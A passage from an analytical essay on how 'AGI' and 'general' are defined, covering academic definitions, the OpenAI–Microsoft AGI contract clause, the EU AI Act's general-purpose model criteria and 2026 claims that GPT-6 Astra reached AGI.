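Goldfeder and colleagues then map the definitions of AGI by two questions. One is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, which is close to the difference between task coverage and runtime learning. The other is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find a fault in every one they examine. Four of their verdicts are:

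| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | Not feasible | No system with finite resources can do well in so many |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Not consistent | Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
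| OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most valuable work | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The idea of a general system is "not consistent" only if "general" has to mean "without limit". A general practitioner treats many illnesses and refers the rest to specialists, and people don't usually see a contradiction in the title.

Their argument for specialisation is partly that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is right about infinitely many tasks, but the argument is weaker for a large finite number, because the same resources can serve several tasks. Suppose each task takes 10 units of training and 100 units are available, enough for ten unrelated tasks. If 8 of the 10 units go on something all the tasks have in common, such as learning to read, the system needs those 8 only once, and the remaining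 92 cover 46 tasks at 2 units each.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite AlphaFold, which succeeded by concentrating on protein structures, and conclude that different AI systems should fold proteins and laundry. They allow an exception for a system that sends each task to the right one of its specialised parts. This exception is large because it includes a language model that uses a protein program when needed.

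In place of AGI, they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. SAI is therefore a demanding form of generality in the learning sense, and they acknowledge that Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs. SAI also has some of the faults they find in other definitions. They leave "utility" undefined, so nobody can yet list the useful tasks outside the human range, and a tester still has to choose which new skills to time. A measure of learning speed also needs to correct for preparation, as Chollet's does.

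### Generality over a stated range

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a paper from January, keeps the word "general" but makes it relative. To call a system general, one has to specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to score the results, and how much time, computing and other resources the system may use. Majumdar then lists nine requirements, including learning within a task, transfer between tasks and keeping to constraints. The requirement for breadth is

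P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where P is the probability for a task drawn at random from the stated distribution, θ is the pass mark and δ is the failure rate we are willing to tolerate. If θ is 70% and δ is 0.05, the system must score at least 70% on at least 95% of the tasks it meets.

Whether a system counts as general depends on the distribution of tasks used to judge it. A system that does well on one task and badly on another passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second, even though its abilities are the same in both cases. A claim of generality is therefore incomplete unless it states the distribution.

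Majumdar goes further and concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality. His proof doesn't support that for the breadth requirement, because it uses a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose a system fails 3% of tasks and the limit is 5%. Replacing 2% of the mix with tasks it always fails would raise its failure rate to 4.94%, and it would still pass. Replacing 3% would raise the rate to 5.91%, and it would fail. So a system whose failure rate is below the limit can still count as general after a small change in the mix.

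He also argues that no computer program can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. We can still test a system, though. If it passed all 300 tasks drawn at random from the stated range, we could be about 95% confident that its failure rate on that range was below 1%.

The game researcher Julian Togelius had made a less formal version of the argument a year earlier, in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025). He writes that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a system that solves every possible problem in a fixed time, and that nobody knows what space "every possible problem" would refer to. He calls human abilities a "motley bunch", good in some areas and bad in others, even compared with those of a raven, a cuttlefish or a Commodore 64.

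He then tries a practical definition of AGI: a system that can do 90% of economically important tasks that need no physical handling, about as well and cheaply as an average professional. He objects that technology changes which tasks are important. Monks copied manuscripts for a living until printing took over that work. If we apply the definition to the work of each period, he says, civilisation has already reached AGI several times. Fixing the list of tasks at January 2025 avoids this, but then AGI means something else the next year. Including all future work makes any claim of AGI untestable, because we would have to wait decades to see what the work was.

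Togelius finds a definition tied to a particular date too short-lived for such a famous concept. But it may be good enough for an employer or a tester, just as car buyers still want to see a roadworthiness certificate even though it expires after a year or so.

### General intelligence and universal intelligence

Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he calls brains "extremely general" because, in theory, their architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He regards both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning that they can in principle carry out any computation. He also thinks LeCun draws the wrong lesson from chess, because he finds it remarkable that people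 invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

The Turing machine argument would count too many systems as general. With unlimited memory and time, a Commodore 64 could also carry out any computation, but somebody would have to write the program. A learner has to find the program from examples, and being able to run it doesn't help the learner find it. Goldfeder and colleagues object, reasonably, that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

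That fraction is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions describe a mushroom. There are 1,024 possible descriptions and about 10³⁰⁸ ways to label them safe or poisonous. Nearly all of those labellings are as patternless as a series of coin tosses, so no learner could use some of the labels to predict the rest. A person who can't learn these labellings therefore doesn't lack an ability that a better mind would have.

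Real problems are very different from random ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues measured the difference by compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases...* (2023). A random labelling has less than a one in 500,000 chance of having a description at least 20 bits shorter than the plain list of labels. But neural networks greatly compressed the labels of many real datasets, which shows that those labels follow patterns.

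The same networks also worked in areas they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data about advertising clicks, airline delays and other subjects into images and gave them to networks built for photographs. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, even though a table has no spatial layout. GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences, and even language models with random weights had some preference for simplicity. One learner can therefore do well in many areas if it favours simple patterns and the areas contain them.

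Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, reach a similar result for problems of finding the best option. For a set of equally likely problems, all search methods perform equally well on average only if shuffling the values among the options always gives another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, swapping two neighbouring stops on a delivery round usually changes its length only a little. Randomly shuffling the lengths among all possible routes would break this pattern, and the new lengths would not describe any real town.

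But people can't always solve a problem that has a short description. *General intelligence*, a reference entry on an AI discussion site, gives the example of working backwards from a hash, a scrambled code that a short program can produce but nobody can practically reverse. The entry also warns against treating people's ability to learn far more subjects than chimpanzees as unremarkable just because no intelligence is perfectly general.

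The size of our own blind spots is harder to settle. A comment on *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* argues that if people were deeply specialised, we would keep meeting things we could never understand, such as octopuses succeeding by plans that made no sense to us. But we can usually work out how an animal does what it does. This is some evidence against large blind spots, though a sufficiently complete one might also keep us from noticing that there was anything to explain.

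LeCun is right that no system is general over every possible function, and Hassabis doesn't claim otherwise. A system can still be general over a stated range, because the theorem concerns all functions and people never need most of them. But Deep Blue is general over chess positions alone, and Cognizant's puzzle solver has some claim to be general over coloured grids, so calling a language model general is informative only if the range is much wider than that. There is no mathematical way to decide which range people should care about.

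People can defend the word "general" without calling today's models AGI. Hassabis said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether a mouse is general

The dispute about Carlsen mixes up how many things people can learn with how well they do them. A commenter replying to Sotala's list of failures separates the two completely. On this view, someone with a doctorate is no more general than a child, only more intelligent, and people are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general. Even a mouse is general, because it continually predicts what it will sense next, moves in response and learns when a prediction is wrong. The commenter thinks anyone who built an artificial mouse could quite easily scale it up to human intelligence, because a mouse's brain seems to work much like a small version of ours.

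In an earlier discussion of the same idea, another participant asked whether a chicken could solve a Rubik's cube. A robot arm turning the faces at random would have a better chance. It makes little sense to call a system general if it can do nothing well, so generality can't be completely independent of skill. The commenter accepted this and claimed only that the two are largely independent.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, offer a way to measure them separately. They arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and record the share that a system passes at each level, ψ(h). Then

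capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the system passes everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, and it grows as the system fails easy tasks while passing harder ones. Four invented systems, on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10, come out like this:

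| What the system passes | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Everything up to difficulty 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 |
| 90% of the tasks at every level | 9 | 3 |

By this measure, an idealised child who passes everything up to 3 is exactly as general as an idealised doctor of physics who passes everything up to 8, as the commenter claimed. Oddly, the system that passes 90% of all tasks is less general than the child, although the system can do three times as much.

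Real data support the view that capability and generality are partly separate. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality (rescaled to allow for the limits of the test) had a correlation of only 0.03. On a test of completing series of letters, the correlation among 48 people was 0.36. Two simple programs did very well on that test but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that followed the pattern they handled best and missed easy ones that didn't. In an object-recognition test the correlation was 0.92, though the design of the experiment may have caused much of this correlation.

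The study also included ten rats, which had to tell new smells from familiar ones. Most scored low on generality, because the number of smells they had to remember hardly affected how often they succeeded. This result covers only one kind of task, so it is not evidence that mice aren't general. Someone would have to test mice on many unrelated tasks to find out whether the commenter is right about them.

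If difficulty means what people find difficult, language models look like the letter-series programs. Gemini 4 Carbon, which can do research-level geometry but makes elementary mistakes, would have high capability and imperfect generality. GPT-6.2 Astra makes fewer such mistakes and would count as more general. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues emphasise that the result depends on the scale of difficulty. These models often find judging positions in a picture harder than algebra, and on a scale that rated it as harder, both would look more general.

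The commenter places language models below mice because they work through text instead of sensing and moving in real time. That ranking depends on which tasks are counted. A mouse can find food in a field it has never seen, which a language model alone can't do, but a language model can learn an unfamiliar computer game and explain a lease, so neither can do everything the other can. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects ranking minds on a single scale for a similar reason, which is that AI can be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

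The commenter's other reason, that models trained on human text could get only about as intelligent as the people who wrote it, is much less convincing now. GPT-6 Astra has helped to improve bounds on prime gaps that specialists had worked on for decades. Developers reached this level partly through reinforcement learning, which the commenter had compared to teaching someone to think for longer without making them more intelligent.

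If generality belongs to a system's basic design and not to its skill, a small language model and a large one of the same design are equally general, just as the mouse and the person are supposed to be. Agüera y Arcas similarly calls the first, barely articulate language models general. The word could then distinguish designs, but a buyer comparing two models of the same design would learn nothing from it.

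## What the word decides in contracts, laws and announcements

For almost seven years, much of what Microsoft got for its investment in OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, so the two companies had to agree who would decide that and how. European officials had a similar problem when a new law covered "general-purpose" AI models and companies needed to know which models qualified. But when OpenAI's president welcomed "the AGI era" in September 2026, no one's rights or duties depended on the word, so he could use it without any test.

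### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company to get it. That July it announced that it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The phrase reflected a condition that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows that condition through OpenAI's later statements.

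OpenAI's board alone could decide whether the company had achieved AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This would have been hard to apply in a dispute. If machines did better than people at 60% of the tasks in an economy, but those tasks earned only 40% of the wages, the machines would meet the definition only if "most" referred to tasks rather than pay. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it stood to regain control of its technology by declaring AGI.

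The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a more measurable definition of AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This makes sense as a financial term, because Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI's systems were capable of earning enough to pay what it was owed. But it is a poor test of generality, since a program that only chose advertisements could pass if it was profitable enough. The result would also depend on competitors. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, says that rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google. If so, an equally good model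 from Anthropic could have stopped OpenAI's model from counting as AGI under the contract, without any change in what OpenAI's model could do.

In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. AGI would then have ended three things:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including the exclusive right to offer its models to software developers through Microsoft's cloud service
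- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would in any case run out after 2030

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models that came after AGI. The clause had therefore already lost its most drastic effect, but it was still worth a lot of money. Quartz (2026) cites a report that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If the panel had confirmed at the start of a year that OpenAI had reached AGI, and OpenAI took in $50 billion that year, OpenAI would have saved $10 billion.

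The announcement named neither the experts nor the test they would use. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was still the profit figure. The companies also set a numerical limit on computing power, which would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before any declaration.

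The clause stopped being a trigger on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Quartz points out that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what it is owed. Everything that had depended on AGI now depended on a date or a sum of money, or had already happened.

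The companies tried a broad definition, a profit figure and a panel before dropping the word, which is some evidence that it was poorly suited to a contract. But they had other reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI wanted to sell through other companies' clouds and both wanted more certainty about payments. They also dropped the clause before anyone had used it, so no panel ever had to decide what counts as a general system.

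### The EU's general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act regulates what it calls general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other companies' products. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide range.

The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, explained in July 2025 how it would apply the definition. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials say that it isn't feasible to list every task a model must be able to do. They use two things that a developer can check more easily. A model is presumptively general-purpose if

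- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, known as FLOP), and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

A common rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. A model with a billion weights therefore reaches 10²³ floating-point operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion weights after 1.7 trillion. The Commission included the output condition because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

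Neither condition measures generality directly, and the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". The compute threshold also depends partly on whom officials want to regulate, though who makes a model doesn't determine how many tasks it can do. The draft threshold was 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it because its examples of smaller models came from universities and non-profit research groups, which it didn't consider typical of the developers the Act was meant for.

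Under the guidelines, the legal definition takes precedence over the numbers. A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it can do only a few things, and a smaller model still qualifies if it does many things well. The Commission gives ten examples. The second text model in this table used 10²² FLOP and all the others used 10²⁴.

| What the model does | Meets both conditions | General-purpose |
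|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on broad internet data | Yes | Yes |
| Generates text, but is competent at few tasks | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes | No |
| Composes music with lyrics | Yes | No |
| Makes sound effects | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
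| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

Six of the nine excluded models pass the numerical test, so that test alone would have misclassified them. Two of the six are image models that turn pictures into pictures. The condition covers turning text into pictures, but the Commission counts them as meeting it. The Commission chose the nine examples to illustrate exceptions, so six in nine isn't the test's error rate. The examples do show that classification ultimately depends on the range of tasks a model can perform, so a chess program trained with ten times the threshold is still narrow in law.

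The Act uses "general" to refer to the range of tasks a model can already do competently. A model that couldn't learn a single new task during use would still qualify if it could already do enough others. Cognizant's small puzzle solver works out rules it has never seen, but it would not qualify, because it produces only coloured grids and its training used very little computation. Even a graphics processor doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would complete only about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ in four hours, some 7,000 times below the threshold.

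In this sense the word does distinguish many language models from many transcription programs, weather models and image sharpeners. The distinction also determines what a company has to do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

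The category fits the purpose of the law reasonably well. A firm that buys a weather model knows what the model is for, but one that builds a tax adviser, a tutor or a medical chatbot on somebody else's language model depends on the developer for information about uses the developer may never have tested. It depends on the developer because people can use the model for so many things, so range of use is a sensible basis for deciding which developers must provide that information.

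But "general" can't separate the leading models from one another. Lawmakers wanted to pick out the most powerful general-purpose models, and a stricter test of generality would not have done that, so the Act adds a category based on capability. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

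Lawyers have complained that the guidelines are still vague. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) points out that "significant generality" remains undefined, which leaves companies unsure and forces them to assess their own models closely. The complaint is fair for borderline models. A music model that writes good lyrics might also write decent wedding speeches, and the guidelines don't specify how many such extra abilities would make it general-purpose. But most commercial models are far from borderline, and a company that disagrees with the Commission has legal recourse, since the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

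### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports him saying that AGI came in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted.

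Two days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been much less enthusiastic about the word. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that he told a podcast, apparently Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term". In 2025 he had told CNBC, more mildly, that it was "not a super useful term". Yet according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he also told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to invent new things that matter, and called that "a very AGI-like thing".

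The two men don't flatly contradict each other. Someone can think a term is badly defined and still feel that it fits a new model, and Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's report of the briefing, in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, declaring AGI could have affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

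OpenAI's written launch materials contained no formal claim of AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Journalists explaining what Brockman meant therefore had to find a definition themselves, and they found different ones. Forlini describes OpenAI's former standard as performing all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, describes that standard as systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's charter, which was still in force, refers to "most" economically valuable work, not all of it.

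Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI, but he gave no benchmark. He noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. He had deleted an earlier post in which he gave the number as 300,000.

Huang had been more specific in March. On a podcast, Lex Fridman described AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked him how many years away it was. Huang replied, "I think it's now." *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how he then narrowed the claim. Huang pointed out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but hadn't said the company had to last. He had in mind something like a social app that an AI agent launches and people use for a couple of months. He put the chance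 of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that between these two claims, on an earnings call in August, Huang dismissed AGI as a goal and said that it had already arrived for certain tasks. "AGI for certain tasks" is a strange phrase, since "general" was supposed to exclude systems that are good only at certain tasks. It makes more sense if "AGI" has come to mean "very good AI".

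### Who benefits from the word

Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly does, since Nvidia had just reached $96 billion in quarterly revenue and sells more chips as AI use grows. That incentive is a reason to want a test that doesn't depend on the speaker, though it doesn't make the claim false.

In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that even "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term, which companies use when they profit from people believing that their software resembles a human mind. They say that talk of a coming machine that can do anything attracts investment and distracts from what existing products do to workers and the public.

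Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related case about research in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025). They think the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and helps some goals win because money and circumstances favour them, with little debate about their merits. They use "generality debt" to describe how a developer can put off hard choices by promising a system for everything. A hospital ordering software to read chest X-rays has to decide which errors matter most, but a laboratory building AGI can leave such questions for later. They want a much wider group of people to help set the goals.

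The history of the clause partly supports them. OpenAI and Microsoft used the same word for years but relied first on a profit figure and then on a panel to settle what it meant. Goertzel's hope of attracting money and collaborators also supports them.

It is harder to show that declaring AGI affects markets. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, but those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, attributes such gains to Astra putting OpenAI back in front of its competitors, which would have happened without the word. Halperin prefers to use interest rates. He argues that if investors expected AI to speed up growth, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. He cites a paper in which Isaiah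 Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

These prices suggest that public markets react to what a model can do, or to which company has the best one, and largely ignore the AGI label. They don't settle the argument about investment, because OpenAI was a private company, and the people who finance private AI companies may respond to its story about AGI even if bond traders don't.

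The main reply to the critics is that people who share a goal need a name for it, even a vague one. Brockman's "mission concept" is a short version of this reply. Goertzel's 2006 workshop is a better example, because researchers who had been hiding their ambitions could hardly have found each other without a name for the subject. Medical charities similarly raise money for "a cure for cancer". Cancer is many diseases and no single treatment is likely to cure them all, but few people think the phrase has done medicine much harm.

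That is a good defence of using the word for a goal, but it doesn't justify announcing that someone has reached the goal. A charity can campaign to end poverty without defining it precisely, but if it announces that poverty has ended, people will ask what income counts as poor and how many people are still below it. The reply also doesn't answer part of the critics' case, because a few companies can decide what the goal is even when its name brings people together around it.

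### Applying the tests to GPT-6 Astra

Astra's status is easy to work out under the EU's rules because they state a test. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the training run passed the threshold for general-purpose models in about 17 minutes and the one for systemic risk in about 28 hours. Astra also writes text and does many things competently, so no exception applies.

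Astra probably falls short of the charter's definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the launch materials didn't include a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which is hard to reconcile with "outperforms people at most work", even allowing for the index's limits.

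Fridman's billion-dollar company is also a usable test, even for people who reject it as a definition of intelligence. Luria says the claim is hypothetical until somebody sees an agent, or one person using a model, build such a business. Two critics, Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, drew up a test of ten things that a well-educated adult is supposed to be able to do, including mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. The games in ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra could do well on the video game task. Hardly any well-educated adults could write such a screenplay, so the list is stricter than the standard it is meant to illustrate.

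Brockman left the standard to each listener at the briefing, so people can disagree with what he said, but no result could prove it wrong. If the Commission classed a transcription program as general-purpose, its developer could challenge that in court by citing the example in the guidelines and showing that the program only transcribes.

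## Arguments for dropping, splitting or keeping the term

Kaj Sotala, who collected the elementary failures of the 2025 models, thinks people should ask about an AI system's particular abilities instead of whether it is general. He argued this in a short comment on the discussion site LessWrong, apparently around the start of 2025, judging by its example of models that kept losing at tic-tac-toe. Few of those who replied deny that "AGI" is vague, but they disagree about whether a vague word can still be useful, and even those who want to drop it disagree about what should replace it.

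### Sotala's argument

Sotala did not number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers adopted the term "AGI" to set their work apart from narrow AI, when nearly all AI was narrow.
2. Language models are general in the sense that developers can train them to do an immense range of tasks, but not in the sense that they can learn widely at runtime.
3. Most people did not expect a system to be general in one of these senses and not the other.
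4. Calling a system general therefore no longer tells people what they think it does, and finer distinctions should replace the word.

The history mostly supports him, but almost from the start "AGI" named a goal as well as a contrast with narrow AI. In *Moving Goalposts*, a discussion from around the beginning of 2026, one participant went back to early definitions to see whether today's models meet them. Most were too vague to test, and the book that introduced the name warned that "general intelligence" was not a fully well-defined term. The clearest standard came from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, who in 2005 called for "educable" systems that could be taught any of the thousands of jobs humans do. Language models have weakened the contrast with narrow AI, but the participant thinks they have not met Nilsson's standard.

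Sotala's description of language models as unable to learn new tasks at runtime has held up less well. He wrote it well before GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, and it is no longer true, at least for short games with a definite end.

A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. Models keep little of what they learn unless software saves it for them, and in the tests by Asawa and colleagues the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain from experience. Sotala has since stressed a different limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Sotala pointed out that METR couldn't tell how much of that improvement carried over to ill-specified tasks, where nobody has defined what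 a good result is. Another participant doubted that the two kinds of task need different skills, and suggested that models are just better at what developers have trained them to do.

Sotala's wording also conflates a method that can be trained on many tasks with a system that can do many tasks. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so although the method worked on many games, each network played only one. A language model has all its skills in one set of weights, which is a stronger kind of generality than Sotala's phrase suggests.

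Sotala imagines going back ten years and describing AI that converses on almost any topic, programs expertly and does doctoral-level science exams. He thinks hardly anyone would have guessed that the same systems lose at tic-tac-toe. He himself once suggested that abstract mathematics might take AI an especially long time because people find it hard, a prediction he now counts as wrong.

But specialists already knew that a machine could score highly on tests without being able to learn. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as a missing number in a series, and guessed at the rest. It could do nothing else. In a 2019 paper, Chollet argued at length that developers can produce skill by supplying training data. Most specialists did not foresee, however, that one machine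 would score highly on nearly everything.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that the word should be dropped. Doctors say that a patient has a fever and then look for the infection, and no one proposes to abolish "fever" because it covers both flu and malaria. Sotala also has to show that the coarse word gets in the way of the finer ones. He has some evidence for that, since people who hear "general" do infer things about a system that may be false. One reply to him denies that the word gets in the way. On this view, people should talk more about specific abilities, but they don't because too few have worked out which abilities matter, not because of the term "AGI".

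### Replies in the thread

Sotala wrote that AI systems are "already increasingly general". One participant replied that this is true of only some systems, and that many useful ones are still very narrow, so the distinction between general and narrow AI is still useful. Sotala could avoid this objection by reserving "AI" for language models and calling everything else statistics, but the participant disliked this because the narrow systems often use the same methods on a smaller scale.

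This is correct, and the EU's rules show that the distinction can matter in law. But the argument only supports using "general" as an ordinary adjective. A hospital can call its scan reader narrow and its chatbot general without taking any view on whether the chatbot is AGI.

Another participant defended the term "AGI" by comparing companies' aims. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are trying to build AGI, while Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which are known for image generators, have more modest aims. The term can still separate people by their aims, as it did in the 2000s. An investor or a regulator can use it to learn something about a company's plans, but not to judge which of two products is better at learning a new task.

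The same participant accepted that "AGI" had become vaguer, but thought this was because the distinction was useful and companies wanted to use it for publicity. Giving up every term that people misuse would be a bad policy, since they can misuse the next one as well. A reader of Toner's essay on the subject already sees this happening to "superintelligence". On the other hand, many people have tried to sharpen "AGI", and so far they have produced precise definitions that disagree, each of which helps only when the listener is using it too.

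A further reply was that the particular abilities don't matter, as long as together they can handle about as broad a class of problems as a person can. Sotala answered that such a system would certainly be dangerous, but so might one with a very different profile. A model could become extremely powerful in a few areas while staying far below people in others, and anyone who only asked when AGI would arrive might overlook it. This is his best reason for dropping the term, because it identifies a mistake the term encourages. For example, a security official waiting for a system that can do everything could miss one that can break into a power company even though it can't tell a coherent story.

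### Toner's fuzzy cloud

Toner reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 essay, though she was less critical of the term's past use. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She notes that love and justice are fuzzy too, so fuzziness is not a fault in itself. When real systems were spam filters and fraud detectors, they met none of the definitions of AGI, and the term only had to indicate a general direction. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others.

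Four definitions of AGI illustrate the effect on conversation. The first requires reasoning, planning and pursuing goals, the second outperforming people at most paid work, the third learning as efficiently as people do, and the fourth a working copy of the human mind. In 2005 a speaker who said "we don't have AGI" was right under all four, so it made no difference which one the listener meant. In 2026 a system may meet the reasoning standard, fail the paid-work one and be in dispute on learning, so "this is AGI" conveys almost nothing until the speaker specifies a definition. In Toner's own example, three people think they agree, but one means OpenAI's o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means something that works exactly like a brain, including consciousness.

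She says the term stopped being useful when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, because it was clearly general in some sense but clearly not at human level in most ways. People then introduced "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as though it were a different idea. She allows that vagueness can be harmless or even helpful in casual use. For example, "AGI-pilled" works as a description of someone who thinks AI will soon be a very big deal because the speaker doesn't have to specify how big.

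Toner's argument implies that the confusion could be temporary. If a later system met all four definitions, people would again agree on how to use the word "general". But by then the other leading systems might well meet them too, and the term would distinguish AI systems as little as it did in 2005. It would have been most informative in the period in between, when people can't agree on how to apply it.

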